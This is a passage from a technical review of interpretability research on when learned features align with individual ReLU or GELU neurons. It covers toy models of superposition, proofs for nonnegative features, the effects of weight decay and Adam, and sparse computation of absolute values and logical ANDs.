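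Networks with five hidden ReLU layers also separated the six features in every layer. When Whittington and colleagues cubed each input value, so that the network first had to undo a nonlinear distortion, the early layers mixed features and only the later ones separated them. This fits the theory's requirement that activations be linear in the features. Autoencoders, including ones trained on nonlinear mixtures, gave similar results. Shapes3D is a set of rendered images with six underlying factors, such as colour and size. Adding a ReLU to the internal code of a standard model, the β-VAE, improved its score for separating these factors.

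All these networks were trained with a penalty on their activations, except the β-VAE, whose loss has a term with a similar effect. The results therefore confirm that nonnegativity and low energy together can produce alignment, but they don't show what ReLU does in a network trained for accuracy alone.

### A proof for nonnegative features

*Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) proves an alignment theorem for classifiers with nonnegative features. Mixing is a disadvantage in this setting for a different reason. Positive contributions to the same neuron add up, and the square of a sum of positive numbers is larger than the sum of their squares.

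The network's input is some invertible function of n features. An encoder turns it into n activations, and a linear readout without a bias turns those into a score for each class. Zhou and Klindt assume that

- the features are nonnegative and, within each class, independent and exponentially distributed, with averages that depend on the class;
- all classes are equally common, and the product of the feature averages is the same for every class;
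- telling the classes apart requires all n features, and the layer has exactly n neurons;
- the activations are nonnegative;
- training reaches the lowest possible classification loss and, among the networks that achieve it with a given total variance within classes, selects one with the lowest energy.

The proof starts by showing that the encoder is linear in the features. Under the first two assumptions, the log-odds between any two classes are a linear function of f. A network with the lowest possible loss has to match them, and its readout is linear too. With n neurons this leaves only one possibility,

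a = Af,

where A is an invertible n × n matrix. (With fewer neurons than features, the best encoder is generally nonlinear.) The equation has no constant term because the readout has no bias with which to subtract one. An offset, which rescued the 45-degree code earlier, is therefore not available.

When only one feature is nonzero, the activations are a positive multiple of that feature's column of A. ReLU activations can't be negative, so the column can't have negative entries. This holds for every feature, so A has no negative entries. That already excludes the 45-degree code, which needs a weight of −0.71.

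The energy comes next. Let μᵢ be the average of feature i within a class. An exponential distribution has a standard deviation equal to its average, so the total variance within classes is

C = Σⱼ Σᵢ Aⱼᵢ² E[μᵢ²],

where E is an average over classes. The energy is C plus the average squared activation at the class averages:

energy = C + Σⱼ E[(Σᵢ Aⱼᵢμᵢ)²].

Multiplying out the square gives terms with Aⱼᵢ², which add up to C again, and cross terms for pairs of different features:

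energy = 2C + 2 Σⱼ Σᵢ﹤ₖ AⱼᵢAⱼₖ E[μᵢμₖ].

The cross terms have no negative factors, so the energy is at least 2C. A diagonal matrix A with suitable entries reaches this minimum without increasing the classification loss.

Every other minimum must also have cross terms of zero. Since the feature averages are positive, AⱼᵢAⱼₖ must be zero for every neuron j and every pair of different features i and k, so each row has at most one nonzero entry. A is invertible, so no row is all zeros and no two rows use the same feature. A is therefore a permutation matrix with positive rescaling, which assigns one feature to each neuron.

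Without the last assumption, the preference for low energy, any invertible matrix with no negative entries achieves the same classification loss, including matrices whose neurons all mix features. Nonnegativity excludes rotations of the aligned code, but the preference for low energy is needed to exclude these other mixtures.

### Weight decay and other changes

Zhou and Klindt tested the theorem with five features and 100 classes. They used a fixed random network to turn the features into inputs, then trained an encoder of the same shape on 10,000 labelled examples with the Adam optimiser. They measured alignment by matching each neuron to a different feature and averaging the correlations. Perfect alignment scores 1, while a 45-degree code for two uncorrelated features of equal variance would score 0.71.

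The main comparison covered encoders with a ReLU or a linear output, trained on exponential features or on features drawn from the surface of a sphere. A linear map could recover the features almost perfectly in all four cases. The learned features moved towards the neuron axes only when the encoder had a ReLU output and was trained on exponential features, and they moved slowly. These runs had no weight decay.

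Adding weight decay made alignment faster and more reliable. The results below are for exponential features and a ReLU output, with ten runs per setting and up to a million updates per run.

| Weight decay | Runs that reached 0.90 | Median final score | Median updates to reach 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 10 | 0.878 | 640,000 |
| 0.003 | 7 of 10 | 0.946 | 569,000 |
| 0.01 | 9 of 10 | 0.993 | 297,000 |
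| 0.03 | 10 of 10 | 0.987 | 133,500 |

The last column covers only the runs that reached 0.90. With only ReLU and the classification loss, most of the networks did not align within a million updates. Weight decay penalises weights, which indirectly discourages large activations, so it could play the role of the bias towards low energy in the theorem.

Zhou and Klindt then kept weight decay at 0.03 and relaxed the other assumptions one at a time, again with ten runs each.

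| Change | Mean score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.994 |
| Features correlated within classes (0.5) | 0.968 |
| Gamma instead of exponential distributions | 0.990 |
| Weibull distributions | 0.984 |
| Log-normal distributions | 0.668 |
| Entropy differs strongly between classes | 0.662 |
| The same, with a bias in the readout | 0.962 |
| Feature signs flipped with probability 0.1 | 0.770 |
| Feature signs flipped with probability 0.5 | 0.049 |
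| Leaky ReLU output | 0.987 |
| Linear output | 0.968 |
| No weight decay | 0.829 |

Even with a readout bias that could subtract an offset, the networks ended up close to the axes instead of learning a rotated code.

Signed features caused the largest drop, to a score of 0.049. This is far below 0.71, so an ordinary rotation can't explain it. If the sign flips are independent of the class, the label depends only on the size of each feature, and encoding the sign wouldn't help the network classify. A neuron that encoded the size of one feature perfectly would have zero correlation with the signed feature at a flip probability of 0.5. At 0.1, the correlation would be 0.69 for an exponential feature with a fixed average, rising towards 0.8 as the averages differ more between classes. The measured scores of 0.049 and 0.770 fit this pattern. The networks may have aligned with the features' sizes,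 which the score doesn't measure.

### The linear output

The linear-output result is the hardest to reconcile with a ReLU-based explanation. The networks still scored 0.968 with no nonlinearity on the five activations and no constraint keeping them non-negative. Replacing the linear output with ReLU raised the score by less than 0.03 in this setting.

Zhou and Klindt caution that these changes don't test whether each assumption is necessary. Their theorem gives sufficient conditions for alignment, so alignment without one of them doesn't contradict it. But something other than ReLU must have selected the axes in these runs.

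The classification loss can't have determined the code's orientation, because a linear layer has rotation symmetry. Nor can weight decay, because a rotation leaves the sum of squared weights unchanged. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) makes the same point about products of two weight matrices, and adds that AdamW's weight decay, which shrinks the weights directly at each step, also commutes with rotation. With plain gradient descent and initial weights drawn from a rotation-symmetric distribution, every orientation of the code would be equally likely.

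The most likely remaining explanation is Adam, which scales each weight's update separately. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) proves that gradient descent commutes with every rotation and that Adam does not.

Singh demonstrated the effect in a small transformer trained on modular addition. He made two copies that computed the same function but differed by a rotation inside each attention head, then trained both on the same data in the same order. The copies stayed identical up to rounding error with plain gradient descent and with scalar-Adam, a variant of Adam that uses one shared scale for all weights. With ordinary Adam they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the matrices that determine their attention scores differed by 56 percent.

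Larger models also provide indirect evidence. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* tentatively attributes the special axes in the residual stream to Adam's separate scaling of each dimension, after ruling out layer normalisation and limited numerical precision. Caples and Neuhaus note in a follow-up that Anthropic reached this hypothesis by elimination.

The claim that Adam aligned the linear-output networks is still a conjecture. Singh shows that Adam's solutions depend on the coordinates, but does not show that they line up with neuron axes. Adam can't be sufficient by itself, since the linear-output networks in Zhou and Klindt's main comparison were also trained with it and still mixed features. Those networks had no weight decay. Perhaps weight decay keeps the weights moving after the classification loss levels off, which would give Adam's coordinate-dependent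 steps more time to rotate the code toward the neuron axes.

Whittington and colleagues' experiments count against a general version of this idea. The researchers also used Adam and penalised squared weights, yet their networks mixed features when they removed the penalty on negative activations. Their setup differed from Zhou and Klindt's, including in its use of 188 hidden neurons for six features and a weight penalty inside the loss, whose gradient Adam rescales along with the rest. Repeating Zhou and Klindt's linear-output runs with gradient descent or scalar-Adam, at the same weight decay, would show whether Adam is responsible.

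## Toy models that avoid their ReLU and toy models that need it

The argument that elementwise functions encourage features to align with neurons comes largely from two small models. Elhage and colleagues trained one only to store features and the other to compute the features' absolute values. Features aligned with neurons in both models, but only the absolute-value task needs the hidden ReLU.

### Adding a ReLU to the hidden layer

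The storage model is the compression model behind the pentagon with one change, a ReLU on the hidden layer:

h = ReLU(Wx)
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The model adds no bias before the first ReLU. Elhage and colleagues used ten features and five neurons, and gave feature i an importance of 0.75ⁱ, so each feature counts three quarters as much in the loss as the one before it. Networks this small were hard to optimise, so they trained 1,000 for each level of sparsity and showed the one with the lowest loss. The results therefore describe the lowest-loss networks, though typical solutions often looked similar.

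The ReLU makes the individual entries of W meaningful, which they weren't with a linear hidden layer. Many rows of W have a single large entry, so the corresponding neurons each represent one feature.

The number of monosemantic neurons depends on how often the features are present. When each feature is present at least half of the time, all five neurons are monosemantic, which leaves five of the ten features without a neuron. When each is present between about 20 and 50 percent of the time, the three most important features keep their own neurons and the next three share the other two. At 8 percent and below, no dedicated neurons remain, but the code still follows the axes in a looser sense, since features correspond to particular sets of neurons. At 4 percent and below, each feature has its own pair of neurons, which uses all ten possible pairs. Hobbhahn repeated these experiments in *More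 findings on memorization and double descent* and got essentially the same results.

A case with two features and two neurons shows why rotation causes errors in this model. In the 45-degree code, ReLU sets the first neuron to zero whenever f₂ is larger than f₁. With b = 0, the readout Wᵀ then returns the average (f₁ + f₂)/2 for both features. If only feature 2 is present, with value 1, the output is (0.5, 0.5) instead of (0, 1). A readout with its own weights could recover a lone feature exactly, but this model has to use Wᵀ, so the rotated code fails even when only one feature is active. For two features that are always present and uniform between 0 and 1, the rotated code has an average squared error of 1/24, a quarter of their total variance, while the aligned code has none.

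### Escape through a positive bias

Elhage and colleagues raised the main objection to this model themselves. The task is to return x, and the hidden ReLU doesn't help with that but only restricts which codes the layer can use. They report that if the hidden layer has a bias, training makes all the biases positive, which moves the neurons into the range where ReLU leaves its input unchanged. They call this "a significant mark against studying this toy model".

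To see what the bias does, add a constant vector c to the pre-activations, large enough that every entry of Wx + c is positive on every input. The ReLU then changes nothing, and

h = Wx + c
x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + Wᵀc + b).

The term Wᵀc is a constant, so the output bias b can cancel it. This leaves the model with a linear hidden layer, and its rotation symmetry returns if b changes to match each rotation.

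The same c works for every orientation of the code. Rotation doesn't change the length of Wx, and no entry of a vector can be lower than minus the vector's length. So if every entry of c exceeds the greatest length of Wx on the data, every entry of Wx + c stays positive however the code is rotated, and the rotation doesn't change the loss.

This doesn't contradict the proof that only permutations commute with ReLU, because the data now reach only pre-activations where ReLU is straight.

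Leaving out the hidden bias prevents this only if there are few features. With many, Elhage and colleagues found that the network imitates a bias by averaging over them. Suppose a neuron gives the same small positive weight to all n features, in addition to its other weights. If the features are always present and uniform between 0 and 1, their sum has a mean of n/2 and a standard deviation of about 0.29√n. For ten features the standard deviation is 18 percent of the mean, but for 100 it is only 6 percent, so the sum is nearly constant. The sum varies more, relative to its mean, when features are rare. If each is present 5 percent of the time, the standard deviation for 100 features is about 50 percent of the mean, and it takes roughly 7,700 features to reduce that to 6 percent. This was one reason for keeping the model so small.

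The storage result therefore supports a narrower claim than people sometimes draw from it. *Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition*, an explainer on the original work, makes a typical broader claim that when a layer has more neurons than features, elementwise functions give the model a strong incentive to put each feature on a neuron. For pure storage, this holds only if the network can't or doesn't use an offset. One possible reason is the lack of a hidden bias, if there are few features. Another is that an offset increases activity, if training penalises it.

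A model that can avoid its ReLU won't necessarily mix features across neurons. Storing them along neuron axes is still one of the solutions with the lowest loss, and something other than the loss can favour it. Zhou and Klindt's classifiers, for example, ended up near the axes even when a readout bias would have let them subtract an offset.

### Networks with hidden biases

After replicating the storage model, Hobbhahn switched to a more standard MLP, with separate weights and a bias in each layer and a ReLU only between the layers. He trained it to reproduce its input and plotted the hidden layer in two dimensions. The plots showed horseshoe shapes around the point where networks stopped memorising individual training examples and started to learn general features. He explains these shapes as a circle that the bias has pushed into the quadrant where both neurons are positive. The values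 were often negative before the bias was added, and the bias was always positive. A circle has no preferred axes, so it is what we should see if the network uses its bias to avoid the ReLU, although the horseshoe suggests that the ReLU still clipped part of the circle.

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, studied a harder task. A fixed random matrix compressed 512 features into 64 numbers, and the network had to recover the original values. It had 1,024 hidden neurons with biases and a readout without one. Each feature was present one time in 64, so an average input contained eight. Unlike the storage model, this network can use the ReLU's nonlinearity, because compression makes absent features look slightly present and a ReLU with a negative bias can filter out these small false values.

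Networks trained with different learning rates reached the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one dedicated neuron and another five had two. At low learning rates, many neurons responded to most of the features. Jermyn and colleagues suspect that these solutions are separate minima with no path of equal loss between them, because the number of monosemantic neurons changed little once the loss had levelled off. If so, the solutions aren't related by a rotation symmetry, which would connect them continuously.

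Monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, while polysemantic neurons had positive ones. Jermyn and colleagues used this difference to encourage monosemantic neurons during training. They started the biases at about −1, which switched every neuron off, then slowly decayed them towards zero until the neurons began to respond. Most features then got a dedicated neuron at every learning rate they tried.

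Even these networks kept a group of polysemantic neurons with positive biases, and the group was slightly larger than the number of input dimensions. There were 33 such neurons with 32 input dimensions, 65 with 64, and 130 with 128. The product of the weights into and out of these neurons was very close to a low-rank identity matrix. Together the neurons passed on a nearly linear copy of the input, which raised each output slightly in proportion to its feature. Their positive biases kept them away from the corner of the ReLU, and their readout weights cancelled those biases almost completely.

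Jermyn and colleagues could not explain why there was one more neuron than dimensions. The reason may be that the readout has no bias, so its weights have to cancel the offsets on their own. If 64 neurons carry 64 independent numbers, every nonzero set of offsets affects the output. A 65th neuron adds a direction that the readout can map to zero, and the offsets can lie along it.

In these layers, neurons whose inputs fall on both sides of the ReLU's bend carry one feature each, while those whose inputs stay on one side mix many. The low-learning-rate networks suggest that this is not a general law, however. They reached the same loss with mostly mixed neurons, through an algorithm that Jermyn and colleagues could not work out.

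### A task that needs the bend

For their second model, Elhage and colleagues let the features range from −1 to 1 and trained the network to output the absolute value of each. The two layers have separate weights:

h = ReLU(W₁x)
y′ = ReLU(W₂h + b)

Two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value exactly:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

If x = 0.8, the activations are 0.8 and 0. If x = −0.8, they are 0 and 0.8. The sum is 0.8 in both cases. With three features and six neurons, the trained network used this solution. Each feature had one neuron for its positive values and one for its negative values, and the readout added the two. The solution could vary only in the order of the neurons and in the scale of each neuron's incoming weights, with its outgoing weights scaled inversely to match.

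A model can't use a positive hidden bias to avoid its hidden ReLUs on this task. If the bias keeps every hidden neuron in its linear range, the hidden layer passes on only linear functions of x, so each output is the ReLU of a linear function. As x₁ goes from −1 to 1, such an output can rise or fall, but it can't fall and then rise again as |x₁| does.

Now consider two features and four neurons, and place the two pairs of neurons on the diagonals. Leaving out the factor of √2, the activations are

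ReLU(x₁ + x₂), ReLU(−x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

This is the paired code that stores two signed features without error. For absolute values it fails, because adding within each pair gives |x₁ + x₂| and |x₁ − x₂|, which aren't enough to recover |x₁| and |x₂|:

| Input | \|x₁ + x₂\| | \|x₁ − x₂\| | \|x₁\| | \|x₂\| |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) or (−1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) or (0, −1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

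The readout can also use the differences within each pair, so the table alone doesn't settle the matter. Everything that a linear readout can produce from the four activations has the form

α|x₁ + x₂| + β|x₁ − x₂| + γx₁ + δx₂ + k.

To match |x₁|, this has to equal 1 at both (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Averaging the two conditions removes γ and leaves α + β + k = 1. It also has to equal 0 at (0, 1) and (0, −1), and averaging those two conditions gives α + β + k = 0, so no readout satisfies both. The ReLU on the output doesn't help, since it only relaxes the second condition to α + β + k ≤ 0.

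Each of these four inputs has only one active feature, so sparsity does not prevent errors here. In storage, by contrast, a rotated code with a free readout made errors only when features occurred together. If one of the two features is present at a time, each equally often and with either sign, the best readout assigns half the magnitude to each output. The squared error is then half the squared signal, however rare the features are.

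Other angles that mix the features fail too. A ReLU neuron without a bias has its corner where its pre-activation is zero, and |x₁| has its corner at x₁ = 0 for every value of x₂. Corners along different lines can't cancel each other, so an exact network needs at least one neuron whose pre-activation depends on x₁ alone.

One such neuron per feature is enough if the hidden layer has biases, because

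|x₁| = 2 ReLU(x₁) − x₁.

Two of the four neurons can compute ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂). The other two can hold (x₁ − x₂)/√2 and (x₁ + x₂)/√2, each with an offset of √2 to keep it positive. The readout subtracts the offsets, recovers x₁ and x₂ from the rotated neurons, and outputs both absolute values exactly. Half of the layer is polysemantic and could be rotated to any angle. The model that Elhage and colleagues trained has no hidden biases, so it would need pairs of opposite neurons to carry the linear part. With only two neurons per feature, it has too few for this, and the fully aligned network is the only exact solution.

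Jermyn and colleagues also trained networks to output absolute values from compressed inputs, with 2,048 neurons for 512 features. The more monosemantic networks had lower loss, whereas on the recovery task the loss had been the same. Training still didn't reliably produce them. Starting the biases at −1 was no longer enough, and the networks also needed a high learning rate or slower bias decay. Jermyn and colleagues suggest that this task takes longer to learn, so fast decay removes the negative biases before the network becomes monosemantic.

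### Storing and computing

To store a feature, a layer has to keep its value recoverable by a linear readout. The ReLU is an obstacle to this, but a network can get around it by adding an offset that keeps the neuron's input positive. Computing with a feature means producing a nonlinear function of it, and the ReLU's bend supplies the nonlinearity. Each neuron has only one bend, at a single value of one weighted sum. Rotating features away from the neuron axes therefore makes computation harder where the network uses the bend on individual features. Elhage and colleagues make a similar point about the brain, describing a dedicated neuron as a good way to transform a feature nonlinearly.

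The condition "on individual features" matters, because some nonlinear tasks are indifferent to rotation. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, studied a network whose neurons square their pre-activations and whose single output is their sum. The target is a weighted sum of squared features, v₁x₁² + v₂x₂² + …. For independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, and with the best output bias, the expected loss is

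(E[x⁴] − 1) Σᵢ (|wᵢ|² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²,

where wᵢ is the direction of feature i. Only lengths and dot products appear, and rotation changes neither. The network squares every feature, yet rotating its neurons costs nothing.

This works because the sum of the squared pre-activations is the squared length of a vector, which rotation doesn't change. The 45-degree code would fail if the network had to output x₁² and x₂² separately. Its neurons output (x₁ + x₂)² and (x₁ − x₂)², and linear combinations of these can give x₁² + x₂² or x₁x₂ but not x₁² alone. With absolute-value neurons, a rotated code fails even if the network only has to output the sum |x₁| + |x₂|. The diagonal neurons give |x₁ + x₂| + |x₁ − x₂|, which is twice the larger of |x₁| and |x₂|.

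Tasks with on/off inputs allow a wider range of solutions than tasks with continuous inputs. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a ReLU layer followed by a linear readout to compute the AND of every pair of inputs, each of which was 0 or 1. One neuron can compute one AND exactly, as ReLU(v₁ + v₂ − 1). But the trained network was dense, with every neuron contributing to every output, even when there were enough neurons to give each pair its own.

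In the solution Newgas describes, each neuron's incoming weights take just two values, typically around 0.1 and −0.25, in a random-looking pattern. For any two inputs, the neurons fall into four groups according to which weight each input has. The readout adds the outputs of neurons whose two weights match and subtracts the outputs of those whose weights differ. With a bias of 0.05 and no other active inputs, the result is zero unless both inputs are on. Other active inputs add noise, which the readout reduces by averaging over many neurons.

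The corner argument for |x₁| relies on a continuous range of inputs, which fixes the corner at zero. An AND gate only has to be right at four combinations of its inputs, so the corners can lie anywhere between them and the argument doesn't apply. A task can therefore need a nonlinearity without needing dedicated neurons, particularly if its inputs take only a few values.

It can also be hard to tell whether a network is using its ReLU as intended. One toy model appeared to compute the ReLU of 100 features with only 50 neurons, at a lower loss than 50 separate ReLUs would allow. In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) found that the advantage arose because the setup unintentionally mixed the inputs into the target outputs. When they separated the ReLU part of the objective from the mixing part, the advantage grew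 with the size of the mixing and disappeared without it. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) later changed the loss to the mean fourth power of the error, and the network then did appear to compute all 100 functions with shared neurons.

### GELU on the hidden layer

GELU is nearly straight well above zero, so a storage network can use a positive offset to avoid its nonlinearity, much as with ReLU. Jermyn and colleagues tested GELU on the recovery task and again found monosemantic solutions, but the initialization had to be chosen more carefully. With ReLU, any initial bias below about −1/8 worked at this feature frequency, but with GELU the share of monosemantic neurons peaked sharply at an initial bias of about −1, slightly below the point where GELU reaches its minimum. Unlike ReLU, which has no scale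 of its own, GELU bends over a fixed range of pre-activations, so the size of the initial weights also matters.

Two other comparisons that include GELU can't show whether hidden features align with neurons. Scherlis and colleagues trained their network with both ReLU and GELU, but they measured how much of a dimension each feature occupied, a quantity that rotation doesn't change. *The Effect of Activation Functions On Superposition in Toy Models* reports that GELU and SiLU networks are more monosemantic than ReLU networks when features are rare, but its networks apply these functions only to the outputs. Their hidden layer is linear, so the loss doesn't depend on how the hidden code is rotated.

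For computing absolute values, a pair of GELU neurons gives

GELU(z) + GELU(−z) = z(2Φ(z) − 1),

which is close to |z| when z is large and to 0.8z² when z is small. At x = 0.5 the pair returns 0.19. Multiplying the incoming weights by four and dividing the readout by four raises this to 0.48. An absolute-value task therefore rewards large pre-activations, which make GELU behave more like ReLU.

With small pre-activations, the diagonal pairs supply approximately (x₁ + x₂)² and (x₁ − x₂)², and the readout still can't separate x₁² from x₂². Shrinking the inputs makes rotation nearly harmless for storage, because GELU's curved part becomes negligible next to its linear part. It doesn't help with computing absolute values, because the linear parts cancel within each pair, leaving only the curved part for the readout.

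## When there are more features than neurons

When features outnumber neurons, an axis-aligned code has to drop some, and the network's loss increases whenever a dropped feature occurs. If features share neurons instead, the network can represent more of them, but they interfere, meaning that one feature's presence disturbs the outputs of others. Whether sharing is worthwhile depends largely on how often features are active together.

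### What sharing costs

The storage model with ten features and five neurons shows the trade-off. When features are rare, its lowest-loss networks give each feature a different pair of neurons. This code works, for example, when each feature has a weight of 0.71 on its two neurons and −0.71 on the other three, and the output has no bias.

Suppose only one feature is active, with value f. Its two neurons have activations of 0.71f, and ReLU sets the other three to zero. The readout for this feature is 0.5f + 0.5f = f. For a feature that shares one of the two neurons, the readout is 0.5f − 0.5f = 0. For a feature that shares neither, it is −f, which the output ReLU sets to zero. The network therefore recovers all ten features exactly, as long as only one is active at a time.

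This works because the hidden ReLU clips the three negative pre-activations. Without it, the output for a feature that shares one neuron would be 0.5f instead of zero. The ReLU clips along the neuron axes, so rotating these weights would generally remove the benefit.

Errors appear when two features are active together, with values f and g, where g is the smaller. If the two features share a neuron, the readout returns both correctly but also gives two absent features the value g. If they don't, it returns f − g for the larger feature and zero for the smaller. The squared error is 2g² in both cases, which averages 1/3 for values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Outputting zero for an active feature also gives an average squared error of 1/3.

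If each feature is present with probability p, dropping five features gives an expected loss of 5p/3. The shared code has 45 pairs of features that can collide, each with probability p², so its expected loss is about 15p² when p is small. By this estimate, sharing is better below p = 1/9. At p = 2 percent, sharing gives a loss of 0.006, compared with 0.033 for dropping five features. The trained networks, whose features also differed in importance, had no dedicated neurons left at 8 percent and below.

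### 100 features and 40 neurons

Elhage and colleagues tested whether features can also share neurons when the network has to compute something. They trained their absolute-value model with 100 features and 40 neurons, gave feature i an importance of 0.8ⁱ, and varied how often features were present. With two neurons per absolute value, 40 neurons are enough for 20 features. The other 80 account for only about 1.2 percent of the total importance, so representing them justifies only a little interference with the 20 most important features.

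When features were frequent, each neuron represented a single feature. As features became rarer, neurons began to respond to several. At intermediate levels of sparsity, many neurons still represented one feature while a minority were highly polysemantic, and the neurons for the most important features tended to stay monosemantic. We can't tell from the losses how much the sharing helped, because changing the sparsity also changes the task.

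Many neurons had one primary feature with a large weight and one or more secondary features with smaller weights. The strongest activations of such a neuron come almost entirely from its primary feature, while weaker ones can come from primary or secondary features. Elhage and colleagues note that neurons in language models often seem interpretable from their strongest activations too, but respond to other things at lower levels. A researcher who looks only at the top examples could mistake a polysemantic neuron for a monosemantic one.

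### Asymmetric superposition

In one network that was only partly in superposition, most neurons computed absolute values in the usual way. A few used a pattern that Elhage and colleagues call asymmetric superposition. One neuron handles positive values of x₁ and negative values of x₂, with very different weights:

a = ReLU(2x₁ − ½x₂)

It adds ½a to the first output and 2a to the second. For each feature, the input and output weights multiply to 1 in size, so either feature gets the right output when it is active alone. The interference is lopsided, though:

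| Input | Activation | Added to first output | Added to second output |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| x₁ = 0, x₂ = −1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |

With weights of (1, −1) in and (1, 1) out, each feature would add a false 1 to the other's output. The asymmetric weights reduce the error in the first output to 0.25 but raise the error in the second to 4. This exchange is worthwhile only because a second neuron inhibits the second output when x₁ is positive.

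Suppose this second neuron computes ReLU(x₁) and has an output weight of −4. When x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the second output receives 4 − 4 = 0, which is correct. Stronger inhibition would still give 0 on this input, since the output ReLU removes negative values. But when x₁ = x₂ = 1, the shared neuron adds 3 to the second output, the inhibiting neuron subtracts 4, and the neuron for positive x₂ adds 1, so the output is 0 instead of 1. The inhibition has replaced a large error that occurred whenever x₁ was positive with a smaller one that occurs only when both features are active.

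Sharing saves one neuron, but adding a neuron only for inhibition would cancel that saving. The arrangement therefore reduces the number of neurons needed only if the inhibiting neuron also has another function.

### Small sets of neurons

Features that share neurons can occupy small sets of neurons, like the pairs in the storage model, instead of pointing in arbitrary directions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim worked out a larger code of this kind in their network that computes the ReLU of 100 features with 50 neurons. The network has no hidden biases, and the features are equally important and each present 2 percent of the time.

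After training with the fourth-power loss, each feature had input weights of about 0.34 on five to seven neurons and about −0.02 on the rest. Each neuron had the larger weight for 10 to 12 features. When one feature is positive and the others are absent, ReLU sets the small negative values to zero, so only that feature's five to seven neurons are active. To check that this set of neurons identifies the feature, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one feature's activations onto another feature's neurons, for every pair with sets of equal size. The second feature always had the largest output.

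The exact sets of neurons the network uses hardly matter. Hand-designed sets of five neurons, arranged to overlap as little as possible, gave 1.12 times the trained network's loss, while computing 50 features exactly and ignoring the rest gave about 28 times that loss. The network also learned the same kind of code when a fixed random matrix first spread the features over 1,000 dimensions, so the code doesn't depend on each feature having its own input coordinate.

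With ordinary squared error, however, the network computed half the features perfectly and did not compute the others, even though all the features were equally rare. Sparsity alone therefore doesn't determine whether features share neurons. The fourth-power loss penalises one large error more heavily than many small ones, which favours spreading the error over all the features.

Networks trained on logical formulas also store features across sets of neurons. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained a network with 16 inputs and 16 hidden neurons to detect whether any of eight ANDs was true. In the neurons that counted as evidence for a true formula, the two inputs of each AND had nearly identical weights, and the biases were clearly negative, so one input alone had less effect than a matching pair. One AND used six of these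 neurons, and one neuron responded to four different ANDs.

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) shows that a layer of about √n log n neurons can store n on/off features if each feature is assigned a random set of roughly log n neurons. Averaging over a feature's neurons gives at least 1 if the feature is on. If the feature is off, the average is small as long as few features are on, so a threshold of ½ recovers every feature.

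### Logical ANDs without alignment

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) asks how many ReLU neurons a layer needs so that a linear readout can return the AND of every pair of n on/off features. The obvious solution uses one neuron per pair, or 4,950 neurons for 100 features. The paper proves that the number of neurons can grow far more slowly than the number of pairs if at most a fixed number of features are on at once.

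In the first construction, each of the m neurons reads a given feature with probability log²n/√m. The weights are 1 and the bias is −1, so a neuron is active only when at least two of its features are on. To find the AND of features 1 and 2, the readout averages the neurons that read both. If both features are on, each of these neurons outputs at least 1. If feature 1 is on and feature 2 is off, a neuron in this group is active only if it also reads another active feature, and few do.

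For n features, a width proportional to log⁸n/ε² keeps the error below ε. This result applies to very large n. Shi and colleagues calculate that log⁸n, using base-2 logarithms, is about 25 billion for a million features, which form 500 billion pairs.

A second theorem drops the first construction's assignment of features to sets of neurons. Every input weight is drawn independently from the same normal distribution and the biases are zero, so every neuron receives input from every feature. The readout for a pair of features adds the activations of neurons whose two weights have the same sign and subtracts the others. If at most one of the two features is on, both groups have the same average activation, so the difference is zero apart from random error. If both are on, weights with the same sign reinforce each other, which spreads the pre-activations further from zero in both directions.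 ReLU keeps only the positive side, so this group has the higher average. The width needed for an error below ε again grows as 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors.

The theorem also holds for a rotated version of this layer, with a readout recomputed from the rotated weights, because multiplying a matrix of independent normal weights by an orthogonal matrix gives another random matrix with the same distribution. Computing ANDs of sparse features therefore doesn't require the features to align with single neurons or small sets of neurons.

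These are existence proofs for on/off features, and they don't compare aligned and unaligned layers of the same width closely enough to show that alignment has no advantage. Hänni and colleagues leave continuous features to future work. That gap matters because computing the absolute values in the previous section exactly requires neurons aligned with individual features. Also, if random weights already make every AND readable, finding a readable AND in a trained network isn't evidence that later layers use it.

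Some results about random codes concern storage more than shared computation. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) store n features along random directions, with k active at a time, and give each AND its own threshold unit. If log k is negligible next to log n, the stored vector needs about 2k log n dimensions for every AND to be right with high probability. The stored features don't need to lie along special axes.

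### Which solution training finds

In the trained networks that Newgas studied, every neuron contributes to every AND, so they resemble the random layer more than the sparse sets. Newgas offers an approximate explanation. With s features on, the variance of the readout's error scales as s²/m for the dense circuit and as s/(√m log²n) for the sparse one. The dense circuit is noisier per neuron but averages over many more neurons, so its error is lower when s is small compared with √m/log²n. Weight decay also favours spreading a computation over many small weights.

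Newgas then froze the first layer at random values, trained only the readout, and got a similar pattern of readout weights. The two-valued weights that training had found improved the loss only by a constant factor. For this task, most of the benefit comes from having many different mixtures of the inputs rather than from their exact directions.

The dense circuit also depends on the inputs being sparse. With 100 inputs, networks tended to learn cruder solutions once about ten were on at the same time, especially when they had no more neurons than inputs. One such solution outputs roughly 0.4 times the sum of the two inputs instead of computing their AND.

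### Too few neurons for a linear code

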